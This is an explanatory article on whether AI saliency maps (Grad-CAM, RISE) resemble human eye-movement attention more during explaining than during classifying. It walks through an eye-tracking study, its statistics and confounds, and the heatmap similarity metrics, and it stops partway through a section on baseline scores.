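# Do AI saliency maps resemble human attention during explanation more than during classification, and what would that show?

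## Saliency maps, human attention maps and the two tasks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores every label on a fixed list, such as horse, sofa or lemon. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why one photograph was labeled "horse" and another "zebra". A saliency map partly explains the classifier's output with a heatmap of the photograph, bright where the image mattered to that output and dark elsewhere. The methods that produce these maps belong to explainable AI, or XAI, the field that tries to help people understand how AI systems work.

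People's eye movements can also be turned into a heatmap of the same photograph, and researchers often compare it with the saliency map. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, made this comparison for people naming what an image shows and for people explaining why the name fits. The saliency maps were more like the heatmaps from explaining than those from naming. This resemblance might reveal something about how the model reaches its label, or it might only mean that a saliency map marks everything relevant to the label, as a person explaining it would.

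Qi and colleagues introduce saliency maps with a photograph of a horse. A map that is bright around the horse's head and thigh suggests that these were the most important features for the model's answer. In a hypothetical example, a person who sees the same photograph and has to name the animal as fast as she can may glance only once, at the head. If she has to explain the name to a small child, she has reason to look at the long face, the mane, the hooves and the tail. The map could be compared with either way of looking, but a match would mean something different in each case.

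### How a classifier's output becomes a saliency map

Vision scientists use the term "saliency map" in other senses. Their saliency models predict where people will look. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, explain that a brighter pixel in the maps these models produce is more likely to attract a person's gaze, and that early versions worked from intensity, colour and the orientation of edges. Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2026), in *Vision toolkit part 3*, a review of methods for analysing gaze, use the term for a smoothed record of where people did look. In XAI, a saliency map involves a classifier and no people. A human attention map is a record of where people looked, or of the regions they marked as important.

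Grad-CAM, one of the most common XAI methods, uses the internal responses of a convolutional neural network. The network slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Each filter's responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Later layers apply new filters to earlier feature maps, so early layers respond to colours and textures and late layers to shapes and objects. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and its grid still preserves where those parts are.

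The method first runs the network on the image as usual. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps $A^k$, where $k$ numbers the maps, and the network gives the label a raw score $y^c$. For every cell of every feature map, the method then computes the gradient, which measures how much the score for "horse" would change if the response in that cell went up slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of each feature map.

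$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

This gives each feature map a single weight for "horse". The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (ReLU) and the result enlarged to the size of the photograph.

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells. One responds to manes, with values of 4 and 0 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row, and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to fence rails, with values of 0 and 5 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, and has a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 2 and −2 in the top row and 0.6 and 0 in the bottom row. ReLU turns the −2 into 0. The final map is bright in the top left corner, faint in the cell below it, and blank where the fence is, even though the fence lowered the horse score.

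Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because regions that lower the score for one label are likely to belong to other things in the picture. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object. With it, a photograph of a cat and a dog gives one map for "cat" that covers the cat and another for "dog" that covers the dog. The maps are coarse, though. In two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, the last feature maps measure 14 × 14 cells, which is enough to locate a cat but not to show that its stripes led to the label "tiger cat".

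How literally one can take the weights depends on the network. In ResNet-50, the classifier that Qi and colleagues examined, only an averaging step and one set of weights separate the last feature maps from the scores. The cells of the map, before ReLU, therefore add up to the score for the label, apart from a constant. But each cell has by then gathered information from well beyond its own patch of the photograph, so the map shows where the evidence lies less exactly than how much each cell contributes. In networks with more layers after the last convolution, the weights are a linear approximation of what those layers compute.

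RISE never opens the network. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treat the classifier as a black box $f$ that takes an image and returns the probability of a label. They define the importance of a pixel as the average probability when that pixel is visible and chance decides what else is. For an image $I$, a random mask $M$ with 1 for visible and 0 for blacked out, and a pixel $\lambda$, this is

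$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. Nobody can try every possible mask, so the method takes a sample:

1. Draw a small grid, 7 × 7 cells in the original experiments, and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, letting neighbouring cells fade into each other, and crop it at a random offset.
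3. Multiply the image by this mask, run the classifier on the result and record the probability of the label.
4. Repeat with new masks, 8,000 of them for ResNet-50, and average the masks with the recorded probabilities as weights.

Write $p_i$ for the probability recorded under mask $M_i$. With $N$ masks the estimate is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{p_1 M_1(\lambda) + p_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + p_N M_N(\lambda)}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

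The masks are made of soft blocks because switching single pixels on and off would need far more samples, and because small scattered changes can distort a network's score in odd ways.

Suppose the probability of "horse" averages 0.60 over the masks that leave the head visible and 0.45 over the masks that leave a patch of sky visible. The sky still gets 0.45 because many of those masks also show the head. Only the differences between pixels are informative, which is easy to forget because researchers usually rescale the finished map to run from 0 to 1. RISE is slow because it runs the classifier thousands of times for one image, but it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 review of XAI for object detection, still presents it as a method for any vision model.

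A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so an experimenter can only cover a region, not remove it, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that the covering biases the predictions. *ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a vision transformer, a type of network that works on image patches. When a mask blacked out a goldfish along its outline and left the background, the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973. Random noise over the hidden pixels lowered that to 0.005. The random blocks used in RISE will rarely match the outline of a fish, but the mask itself always partly affects the model's response.

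Another flaw, which is easier to repair, is that a limited set of random masks does not show every pixel equally often. Xie and colleagues call this pixel coverage bias, or PCB. If a method adds up the scores of all the masks in which a pixel was visible, a pixel that happened to be visible more often gets a higher total. This distorts the map most when the classifier recognises the object from almost any fragment. In the extreme case, the map shows only how often each pixel was visible. For example, if the probability of "horse" averages 0.9 over 8,000 masks, a useless pixel that was visible 4,050 times gets a total of 3,645. A pixel that raises the average to 0.91 but was visible only 4,000 times gets 3,640 and ranks lower.

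The remedy is to divide each pixel's total by its coverage

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} M_i(x)$$

where $K$ is the number of masks. The useless pixel then falls back to an average of 0.90 and the useful one keeps its 0.91. As Xie and colleagues point out, the RISE formula already contains a division of this kind. But it divides by the expected coverage, and when every cell has an even chance of being visible the expected coverage is one half everywhere, so the division leaves the ranking of pixels as it was. PCB-corrected RISE, which Qi and colleagues tested next to the ordinary version, presumably divides by the coverage that the sampled masks actually had.

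This correction matters when comparing saliency maps with human attention. When Xie and colleagues left it out of their own method, the share of maps whose brightest point fell inside a human-drawn box around the object dropped from 87% to 74% on one network. The classifier hadn't changed, so the maps looked less human only because they were calculated differently.

### How fixations become a human attention map

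Eyes do not glide over a picture. They rest on one spot for a moment, a fixation, and then jump to the next. An eye tracker records where the fixations fall, and turning them into a heatmap takes little work. Qi and colleagues start from a grid of zeros, one for each pixel of the image, and write a 1 at the position of every fixation. They then blur the grid with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve, so that each 1 spreads into a soft round spot. For fixations at positions $(x_n, y_n)$ the result is, up to a constant factor,

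$$H(x,y) = \sum_n \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_n)^2+(y-y_n)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 21 pixels. At the viewing distance in the experiment this was half a degree of visual angle, or about a twentieth of the shorter side of the frame that held each image. The blur makes sense because a person who fixates a point sees a small area around it sharply, and because eye trackers are slightly off. In this experiment the researchers recalibrated theirs whenever the error passed one degree.

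The two heatmaps also need a common scale. Qi and colleagues rescaled each saliency map so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. For one of their two similarity scores, they treated both maps as probability distributions, whose values add up to 1.

The human attention map doesn't show how long each fixation lasted or the order in which the fixations occurred. It also pools many people, so it doesn't show any one person's path across the horse. For each task, Qi and colleagues drew one map for participants with a focused strategy, who kept to a small part of the image, and another for those with an explorative strategy, who looked over a wider region.

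Human attention maps can come from sources other than spontaneous gaze. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, also asked people to point with their eyes deliberately or select the relevant area by hand. They had reasons to distrust spontaneous gaze. People tend to look at the centre of a picture whatever it shows, and faces attract their gaze even when irrelevant to the task. People can also look where they expected an object that turns out to be absent, and they can recognise the type of scene instantly, before their eyes move.

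### What bright and dark mean in each map

A dark region in a human attention map is one where nobody fixated, though people may still have seen it in their peripheral vision. A standard convolutional network applies its filters to the entire image, so it processes the sky behind a horse as thoroughly as the horse itself. Müller and colleagues therefore interpret a dark region in a saliency map as one that the network processed but that did not contribute to the classification.

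Even that reading is a little generous, because a dark region may still have affected the model's score. In a Grad-CAM map, the fence from the toy example is dark because it counted against "horse", not because it had no effect. In a rescaled RISE map, the darkest pixel is only the least important one in that image.

Bright regions also mean different things in the two kinds of map. People looked at the bright regions in a human attention map, though they may not have found anything useful there, whereas the bright regions in a saliency map are estimated to have raised the model's score.

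The difference in timing matters most for the comparison of tasks. Qi and colleagues stress that people gather evidence one fixation after another, while a network can process all of it in parallel. A person can therefore stop early. If her attention map for the horse shows one small bright spot on the head, she probably stopped there because the head was enough. A small bright spot in a saliency map cannot have that explanation, because ResNet-50 always processes the whole image.

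### Which human task to compare with

What people look at depends on what they are trying to do. Laborde and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which viewers of the same painting moved their eyes quite differently under different instructions. Yang and colleagues found the same with photographs of everyday objects. Twenty people first looked freely at 160 images for five seconds each. In a second session, they saw the images again with a label and typed an explanation of why the label fitted. Their gaze was more focused when explaining than when just looking. A picture of a horse therefore has no single human attention map, and anyone comparing a saliency map with human attention has to choose which task people perform.

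Qi and colleagues gave participants two tasks. In the classification task, participants saw a list of 20 labels at the start and then named each image aloud as soon as they recognised it. In the explanation task, they saw the same images with the correct labels and typed why each label applied, based on how they had classified the image earlier. Qi and colleagues asked them to imagine a reader who did not know the category, such as a very young child, and to include enough detail from the image for that reader to learn the category.

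The case for the classification task is straightforward. A saliency map highlights the regions that contributed to a classifier's output, so its human counterpart is a person classifying. Yang and colleagues argue for the explanation task. They reason that the purpose of XAI is to provide explanations, so a saliency map should resemble the gaze of people who explain, preferably those who explain well. They built their benchmark from participants with an explorative strategy because, in their data, more explorative gaze was associated with explanations that experts rated higher.

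Qi and colleagues had reason to expect people to look at different things in the two tasks, which would make the two choices matter. To name an image, a person needs only enough information to settle on a label, but may need all the relevant information to explain it.

Both arguments have weaknesses. The case for classifying treats gaze as a trace of the decision, but gaze reveals little about the decision when a person recognises a horse at a glance. The case for explaining rests on what people want from a saliency map, which does not affect how the map is computed. A human explainer adapts to the listener, but neither the Grad-CAM nor the RISE formula has a term for what the viewer already knows.

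The choice of task reflects a distinction between two standards for an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with human judgement, and researchers often measure it as similarity to a human attention map. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. For a heatmap, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, require that each pixel's score represent its influence on the prediction. A faithful map can be less plausible, as Petsiuk and colleagues' example of a car on a road shows. If the classifier has learned to answer "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map is bright on the road, which lowers its score in any comparison with people who look only at the car.

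## The eye-tracking study that compared classifying with explaining

To test whether the task matters, Qi and colleagues recruited 62 people aged 18 to 37 at a local university, 52 of them women, and had each of them do both tasks. They chose 160 photographs, eight from each of 20 categories. Nine categories were natural, such as ant, lemon and zebra, and eleven were man-made, such as broom, harp and sofa. The categories were at the level people normally use to name things ("lion", not "mammal"), and image classifiers commonly use them as labels too. The photographs varied in how complex the object was and how much the background stood out.

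### What participants saw and did

Each classification trial began with a cross in the upper left corner of the screen. Once the participant had looked at the cross for a quarter of a second, the photograph appeared on the right, so her first fixation on it was planned and not just where her eyes already were. She named the object aloud, and a microphone recorded how long she took. The photograph vanished as soon as the equipment detected her voice, according to *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which reused these gaze data to make saliency maps more human-like.

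In the explanation task, the correct label appeared where the cross had been, with a text box below it. Participants therefore read the label, such as "horse", before looking at the photograph. They typed their explanation and pressed Enter to end the trial, so they could look at the photograph for as long as they liked.

Before starting, participants read a sample explanation for a photograph of an elephant. It listed the trunk, something that looked like a tusk, and a big triangular ear, and it described where the trunk was and how the parts were shaped. Participants then practised on three images from other categories. If an explanation used too little information from the image, the researchers reminded the participant of the instructions and the sample.

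After both tasks, all participants took tests of working memory, selective attention, task switching, planning and English vocabulary. These let Qi and colleagues check whether participants' eye-movement patterns predicted their performance beyond what general ability predicted.

### How hidden Markov models sort people into two strategies

Comparing how much two people look around is easy for a single photograph but harder across 160 photographs with different things in different places. To make that comparison, Qi and colleagues used a statistical method that Chuk, Chan and Hsiao described in *Understanding eye movements in face recognition using hidden Markov models* (2014). In that work, people with an "analytic" gaze pattern, which takes in the eyes as well as the centre of the face, responded more slowly than people with a "holistic" pattern but were about as accurate.

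A hidden Markov model describes gaze as movement among a few regions of interest. Each region is a two-dimensional bell curve, so fixations are densest near its centre. The model also includes the probabilities of starting in each region and of moving from any region to any other. It is called "Markov" because the next region depends only on the current one. The regions are "hidden" because the eye tracker records only the positions of fixations, so the method has to infer which region each fixation belongs to.

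For fixations $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model gives the likelihood

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T}\pi_{z_1}\,\mathcal{N}(x_1;\mu_{z_1},\Sigma_{z_1})\prod_{t=2}^{T}a_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\mathcal{N}(x_t;\mu_{z_t},\Sigma_{z_t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the region of fixation $t$, $\pi$ is the set of starting probabilities, $a$ is the set of probabilities of moving between regions, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the bell curve with centre $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. The sum covers every way of assigning the fixations to regions.

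Suppose two models of the horse photograph have the same two regions, head and body. In the first, gaze starts on the head with probability 0.9 and moves from head to body with probability 0.2. In the second, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If someone fixates the head and then the body, the probability of this order is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 under the first model and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 under the second, so their gaze fits the second model better. The full calculation also accounts for how close each fixation is to the centre of its region.

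One model per person is enough for faces, because the eyes are always in roughly the same place. A spot on a photograph of a horse has no counterpart on a photograph of a harp. Hsiao, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Eye movement analysis with hidden Markov models (EMHMM) with co-clustering*, solved this problem by fitting a separate model for each person and each image. Qi and colleagues applied their procedure as follows:

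1. Fit a model to one person's fixations on one image, trying from one to ten regions and letting a Bayesian criterion weigh a closer fit against extra complexity.
2. Repeat this for every person and every image.
3. Divide the people into two groups so that members of a group look at the images in similar ways. A person has to stay in the same group for all 160 images.
4. For each image, build one representative model for each group.

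In the 2021 study, 61 people looked at photographs of animals and vehicles for five seconds each. One group's gaze moved back and forth between the main object and its background, while the other group looked mostly at the object. Hsiao and colleagues called these patterns explorative and focused. Qi and colleagues found a similar division in each of their tasks and used the same names.

The method also places each person on a scale between the two patterns. If $L_E$ is the logarithm of the likelihood of her fixations under the explorative group's models, and $L_F$ the same for the focused group's models, her score is

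$$EF=\frac{L_E-L_F}{|L_E|+|L_F|}$$

For example, if $L_E = -1000$ and $L_F = -1100$, the score is 100/2100, or about 0.05. A positive score means the explorative models describe her gaze better.

The two groups aren't necessarily natural types of people. Hsiao and colleagues let the data determine the number of groups, from one to five, while Qi and colleagues used the procedure to form two. The two groups differed strongly in their gaze, but the procedure had put similar people together. The names are also relative, so an "explorative" classifier explores more than other people who are classifying but may still explore less than a "focused" explainer.

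### Looking was more explorative during explanation

Qi and colleagues also analyzed the gaze data from both tasks together and formed two new groups, because grouping the data within each task separately cannot show which task involves more exploring. The combined analysis included 62 records from explaining and 61 from classifying, because they had excluded one participant's classification data over a suspected tracking error. They could then compare each person's scores in the two tasks on a single scale.

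People looked more exploratively when they explained than when they classified, $t(60) = 11.95$, $d = 1.53$. This $d$ means the average shift between tasks was about one and a half times its standard deviation across people. If the shifts follow a bell curve, more than nine in ten participants changed in the same direction. This is the firmest result in the study, and it doesn't depend on any AI model.

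A person's strategy in one task did not significantly predict their strategy in the other (correlation .16, $p = .21$). With 61 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about .4, so some personal habits may still carry over. In the 2021 study, individual scores were almost perfectly consistent between one half of the images and the other, but those people were only viewing the photographs. Consistency within one task may not extend to a different task.

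In the classification task, focused participants took 945 milliseconds on average to name an image and explorative participants took 1,015, after adjustment for English vocabulary. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Hsiao and colleagues' viewers made about 13 fixations in five seconds. At that rate, a person has time for two or three fixations before naming an animal, which is hardly enough to explore much of it. A human attention map from this task therefore mostly records where many people first looked.

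### Explorative and focused explainers wrote different texts

In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, a conference paper about the same participants, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report 47 explorative and 15 focused explainers in the explanation task. The explorative group made more fixations on the photograph and fewer on the text box. All participants explored natural things more than man-made ones.

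Qi and colleagues evaluated the texts in two ways. Two computer vision experts rated, from 1 to 7, how well each text would teach the category to someone who did not know it. Separately, 124 people read the texts without seeing the photographs and guessed the labels. Two of them read each text.

Explorative explainers received higher teaching ratings than focused explainers, 4.4 against 3.7. But readers correctly guessed the label from 63% of the focused explainers' texts and 53% of the explorative explainers' texts. Both differences remained after Qi and colleagues accounted for English vocabulary. An explainer's score on the explorative-focused scale also predicted both outcomes after they controlled for the cognitive tests.

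The wording of the texts suggests why the two results are opposite. Qi and colleagues looked up each word in published ratings of how strongly people experience it through sight, in which "black and white stripes" scores high. They also measured how close each noun is to the label in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so "chair" is near "sofa". Explorative explainers used more visual words, and focused explainers used nouns closer to the label. Someone who already knows what a sofa is can guess it from "a long chair for several people", but a child who has never seen one may learn more from a description of its shape and parts.

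In the conference paper, Qi and colleagues tested this account with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a relation that runs through a third variable from the part that does not. Wording mediated the relation between gaze and teaching ratings, and no significant direct relation remained once the analysis included the wording measures. For the readers' guesses, only the visual words significantly mediated the relation. These results are correlational, so looking around the photograph may give people more visual details to write about, or people who intend to write about visual details may look around for them.

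The teaching ratings also deserve caution. Qi and colleagues told the two experts to judge whether a text could teach the category through the visual features of the image, so it isn't surprising that more visual texts did better. They also chose raters who were used to thinking about images in terms of visual features. Nobody gave the texts to children or tested whether anyone learned a category from them. The ratings therefore support only the claim that explorative explainers wrote what experts considered good visual descriptions. Yang and colleagues justified their benchmark's design with such ratings, so the same caution applies there.

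### The saliency maps were closer to the maps from explaining

For the comparison with AI, Qi and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 to make three saliency maps of each photograph, with Grad-CAM, RISE and PCB-corrected RISE. Each photograph also had four human attention maps, one for each combination of task and strategy. The researchers assigned people to strategies separately in each task, and a person's strategy often changed between tasks, so the explorative maps from classifying and explaining do not come from the same group of people.

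Comparing every saliency map with every human map gives twelve pairs per photograph. Qi and colleagues scored each pair with two measures. Cosine similarity is higher when the two maps are bright in the same places. KL divergence treats the maps as probability distributions and is lower when they are more alike.

They then ran an analysis of variance, with photographs as the units of analysis, to test whether the scores depended on the task, the strategy, the XAI method or some combination of these.

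| Effect | Cosine similarity: $F$ | Partial $\eta^2$ | KL divergence: $F$ | Partial $\eta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 240.46 | .60 | 133.81 | .46 |
| Strategy | 296.74 | .65 | 350.14 | .60 |
| XAI method | 265.87 | .63 | 176.61 | .53 |
| Task × strategy | 243.68 | .61 | 124.38 | .44 |
| Task × XAI method | 39.97 | .20 | 18.88 | .11 |
| Strategy × XAI method | 2.80 | .02 | 66.15 | .29 |
| All three together | 76.44 | .32 | 11.79 | .07 |

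Every effect has $p < .001$ except the interaction between strategy and XAI method under cosine similarity, where $p = .091$. The effect size of .60 for strategy under KL divergence looks like a misprint, since an $F$ of 350.14 with 160 photographs corresponds to .69.

The first row shows the main result, that the saliency maps matched human attention more closely during explanation than during classification. The $F$ value is large when a difference is consistent from photograph to photograph. Partial $\eta^2$ is the share of variation that an effect accounts for, after setting aside the variation due to the other effects. The task accounts for 60% of this remaining variation in cosine similarity and 46% in KL divergence.

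The $F$ of 240.46 implies that the average difference between the tasks was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across photographs. If the differences follow a bell curve, the saliency maps were closer to human attention during explanation than during classification for nearly nine photographs in ten, averaged over strategies and XAI methods. For KL divergence, it was about eight in ten. The effect is consistent, but a large $F$ doesn't show how similar the maps were to human attention, because even a small advantage produces a large $F$ if it appears on almost every photograph.

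The advantage of explaining over classifying was greater for the explorative strategy, an interaction between task and strategy. The saliency maps best matched the attention of people who explored the image while explaining it. Qi and colleagues found the effects of task and strategy, and their interaction, with each of the three XAI methods separately.

Some of the advantage of explorative explainers may come from how the human maps are made. The explorative explainers' map combines data from up to 47 people, while the focused explainers' map combines data from at most 15 people, who each made fewer fixations. Even if both groups had looked at the same places, the map with more fixations would be smoother and have fewer accidental gaps. Differences in viewing time create a similar imbalance between the tasks.

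The XAI methods ranked in the same order for all four human maps and both measures. PCB-corrected RISE came closest to human attention, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM. Qi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM matched the explorative explainers' maps less closely than even a hand-drawn outline of the object did. The differences between methods were about as consistent as the difference between tasks, although all three methods were applied to the same network.

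The statistical analysis treats each photograph as a unit, so it addresses whether the result would hold for other photographs of this sort. It does not directly test whether the result would hold for other people, because it pools the participants into group maps. The photographs are also not fully independent, since each of the 20 categories supplies eight of them. If saliency maps behave unusually on zebras, for example, that may affect all eight zebra photographs.

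Qi and colleagues conclude that current XAI methods highlight all the features relevant to the model's decision, much as people attend to everything relevant when they explain. They add that the model may also use more features than people do, but warn that its decision process can differ fundamentally from a human's.

### What else differed between the two tasks

Classifying and explaining differed in more than their purpose, and it's hard to tell which difference changed where people looked.

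Viewing time is the most obvious one. A participant saw the horse for about a second before naming it, but could study it the whole time she was typing. Gaze spreads out as fixations accumulate, and some measures of spread are unreliable when there are only a few. Kaspar and König (2011), in *Overt Attention and Context Factors*, dealt with this in a study of repeated viewing. They drew nine fixations at random from each trial a hundred times and averaged the results, which meant leaving out trials with fewer than nine. A one-second naming trial would rarely have that many. Qi and colleagues made their heatmaps from all the fixations on the photograph.

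The short viewing time is in one sense part of the task, because a person who has recognised the horse has no reason to keep looking. But anyone who sees a photograph for one second won't look at most of it, whatever the task. To separate the effect of the task from the effect of viewing time, researchers could show the photograph for a fixed time in both tasks, or compare only the first few fixations.

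The order of the tasks was also fixed. Participants classified all the images before explaining any of them, so they had already seen each photograph when they explained it. Kaspar and König's results suggest that this repetition did not produce the main effect. They showed 45 students the same 48 images five times, for six seconds each time, with no task except to look. With repetition, the students' fixations became longer, their eye movements shorter, and each student's gaze less spread out. The same changes here would have made gaze more focused during explanation, but Qi and colleagues found that it was less focused.

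That is only partly reassuring. Kaspar and König's students had six seconds for their first look and may have seen most of what interested them. Qi and colleagues' participants had about one second, so the explanation task was their first chance to inspect the photograph properly. They had also just spent 160 trials choosing among the same 20 labels, which may have taught them which details distinguish the categories. Having half the participants explain first would not have solved the problem, since they would then have known every label before they classified anything.

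Explainers also saw the correct label, while classifiers had to work it out. This difference alone might affect where people look. Someone who has just read "horse" can go straight to the mane and hooves, while someone without the label first has to locate the object. Grad-CAM and RISE also start from a given label, so part of the resemblance between their saliency maps and explainers' attention could come from having the label rather than from explaining. A third task, in which people see the label and the photograph and only confirm that they match, would help separate these effects.

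Participants had to write as if for a very young child, and the elephant example showed them that a good answer lists visible parts. To do this, they had to find several parts and check what they looked like, which by itself would make them look around the photograph. An adult who asks why something is a horse and not a zebra needs to hear only that it has no stripes. People answering that question might look at much less of the photograph, and it is an open question whether saliency maps would resemble their gaze as well.

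The instructions also gave participants two goals that could conflict, explaining their own earlier classification and teaching a beginner. Someone who had recognised a horse at a glance could honestly explain that by mentioning only the head, but to teach a beginner they would need to describe the legs and tail too. The amount of exploring suggests that many participants were teaching rather than just explaining their own classification.

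Language probably had a smaller effect. Only seven of the 62 participants were native speakers of English, and the others had started learning it at about five years old on average. Participants with larger vocabularies named the images faster and more accurately, and the experts rated their explanations higher. The photograph stayed visible until the participant spoke, so someone who recognised a harp but had to search for the English word could keep looking at it. This would add fixations unrelated to recognition to the classification task, which would more likely have reduced the difference between the tasks than created it. Qi and colleagues list the language background as a limitation, and they controlled for vocabulary when comparing the performance of focused and explorative participants.

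The study covers one network, ResNet-50, and three XAI methods, two of which are versions of RISE. ResNet-50 also makes mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' test, which used a larger image size, it correctly labelled 91% of the 144 photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which such networks usually train, leaving about 13 errors. Qi and colleagues removed the trials in which a person had named the image wrongly, but their comparison with saliency maps included all 160 photographs. For some of them, the network probably favoured a different label from the one that people were naming or explaining.

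The remaining 16 photographs, of horses and sofas, came from another collection. ImageNet's standard list of 1,000 labels has no "horse" or "sofa", only narrower labels such as "sorrel" and "studio couch". Unless the researchers adapted the network, its saliency maps for these photographs correspond to labels that no participant saw. These photographs are too few, out of 160, to account for such a consistent effect, but the possible mismatch makes the horse a slightly awkward example of it.

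## What the similarity scores measure

Qi and colleagues scored each pair of heatmaps with cosine similarity and KL divergence. Both scores improve when the two maps are bright on the same parts of the horse, but they can also improve because one map became broader or smoother, whatever the photograph shows. Either could be why the saliency maps scored closer to human attention during explanation than during classification.

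### Four ways to score a pair of heatmaps

A heatmap is a list of pixel values. Let $X_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the saliency map and $Y_i$ its value in the human attention map. Cosine similarity multiplies the two values at every pixel, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\cos(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i X_iY_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i X_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i Y_i^2}}$$

Doubling a map's brightness leaves the cosine unchanged, but adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel changes it. Heatmaps have no negative values, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 only if no pixel has a value above 0 in both maps.

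The Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each map's average $\bar X$ or $\bar Y$ from its pixels:

$$r(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)(Y_i-\bar Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Y_i-\bar Y)^2}}$$

Adding the same brightness to every pixel no longer changes the score, which runs from −1 to 1. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) analyze eight scores for predictions of where people look in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* They point out that a bright region nobody looked at lowers the Pearson score as much as a dark region that people did look at.

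KL divergence turns both maps into probability distributions, $P$ for the saliency map and $Q$ for the human one. Qi and colleagues use the same version as Bylinskii and colleagues:

$$KL(P,Q)=\sum_i Q_i\log\left(\epsilon+\frac{Q_i}{\epsilon+P_i}\right)$$

A lower KL score means a closer match. Pixels where nobody looked add nothing, because $Q_i$ is zero there. A pixel that people looked at but that is zero in the saliency map adds a very large penalty, whose size depends on the small constant $\epsilon$. Bylinskii and colleagues showed this by setting a random quarter of the brighter pixels in human maps to zero and comparing the damaged maps with the originals. The Pearson correlation fell only from 1 to 0.85, but KL rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map.

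The Dice score compares two areas, $A$ and $B$, so the researcher first has to choose a threshold that separates bright from dark:

$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B)=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

It is 1 for identical areas and 0 for areas that don't overlap. Differences in brightness within the areas have no effect on it.

None of the four scores accounts for how far a bright spot is from the gaze. A spot just beside the gaze counts as a miss, the same as one in the opposite corner, unless blurring makes it overlap the gaze. The choice of score also affects what a good map looks like. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) used each of six gaze-prediction models to derive the best map for each of seven scores. Maps from different models for the same score looked more alike than maps from the same model for different scores.

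### A photograph with nine cells

In this example, a grid divides the horse photograph into nine equal cells. The horse fills four of them, and its head fills one of those four. Someone who names the horse at a glance looks only at the head cell, while someone who explains why it is a horse looks equally at all four. Each row of the table compares a saliency map with one of these two gaze maps.

| Saliency map | Gaze map | Cosine | KL | Pearson | Dice |
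|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Head | 0.33 | 2.20 | undefined | 0.20 |
| Uniform | Whole horse | 0.67 | 0.81 | undefined | 0.62 |
| Whole horse | Head | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Whole horse | Whole horse | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Head | Whole horse | 0.50 | 25.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(KL uses natural logarithms and $\epsilon = 2.2\times10^{-16}$, the value in the benchmark that Bylinskii and colleagues describe.)

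A uniform map gives every pixel the same importance, so it contains no information about any model. When gaze is spread evenly over $k$ of $n$ cells, its cosine with a uniform map is $\sqrt{k/n}$, which depends only on how widely people looked. On a nine-cell grid, the cosine doubles from 1/3 to 2/3 when the gaze spreads from one cell to four. KL has the same weakness, because against a uniform map it equals $\log n$ minus the entropy of the gaze map, and entropy measures spread.

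Pearson correlation avoids this artefact, because a uniform map has no variation to correlate with gaze. Liu and colleagues used Pearson on the same gaze data and also found that saliency maps were closer to gaze during explaining than during classifying. The artefact therefore can't account for the whole task effect.

But Pearson correlation still depends on spread. The saliency map is the same in the third and fourth rows, and it covers the whole horse, as a hand-drawn outline would. Its correlation with gaze rises from 0.40 to 1.00 because gaze is more spread out in the fourth row.

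A wider gaze scores higher, though, only if most of the extra looking lands where the saliency map is bright. If the explainer's four cells include only two on the horse, Pearson falls to 0.10, compared with 0.40 for a single glance at the head. With three on the horse, it is 0.55. The task effect therefore suggests that explainers' additional fixations fell mostly on regions that the saliency maps marked. But almost any map covering the object would score higher for the same reason, whether or not it reflected how the model works.

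### What counts as a high score

A raw score means little unless we know what score an uninformative map would get. Bylinskii and colleagues report these baseline scores for 300 photographs, which 39 people viewed freely for two seconds each.

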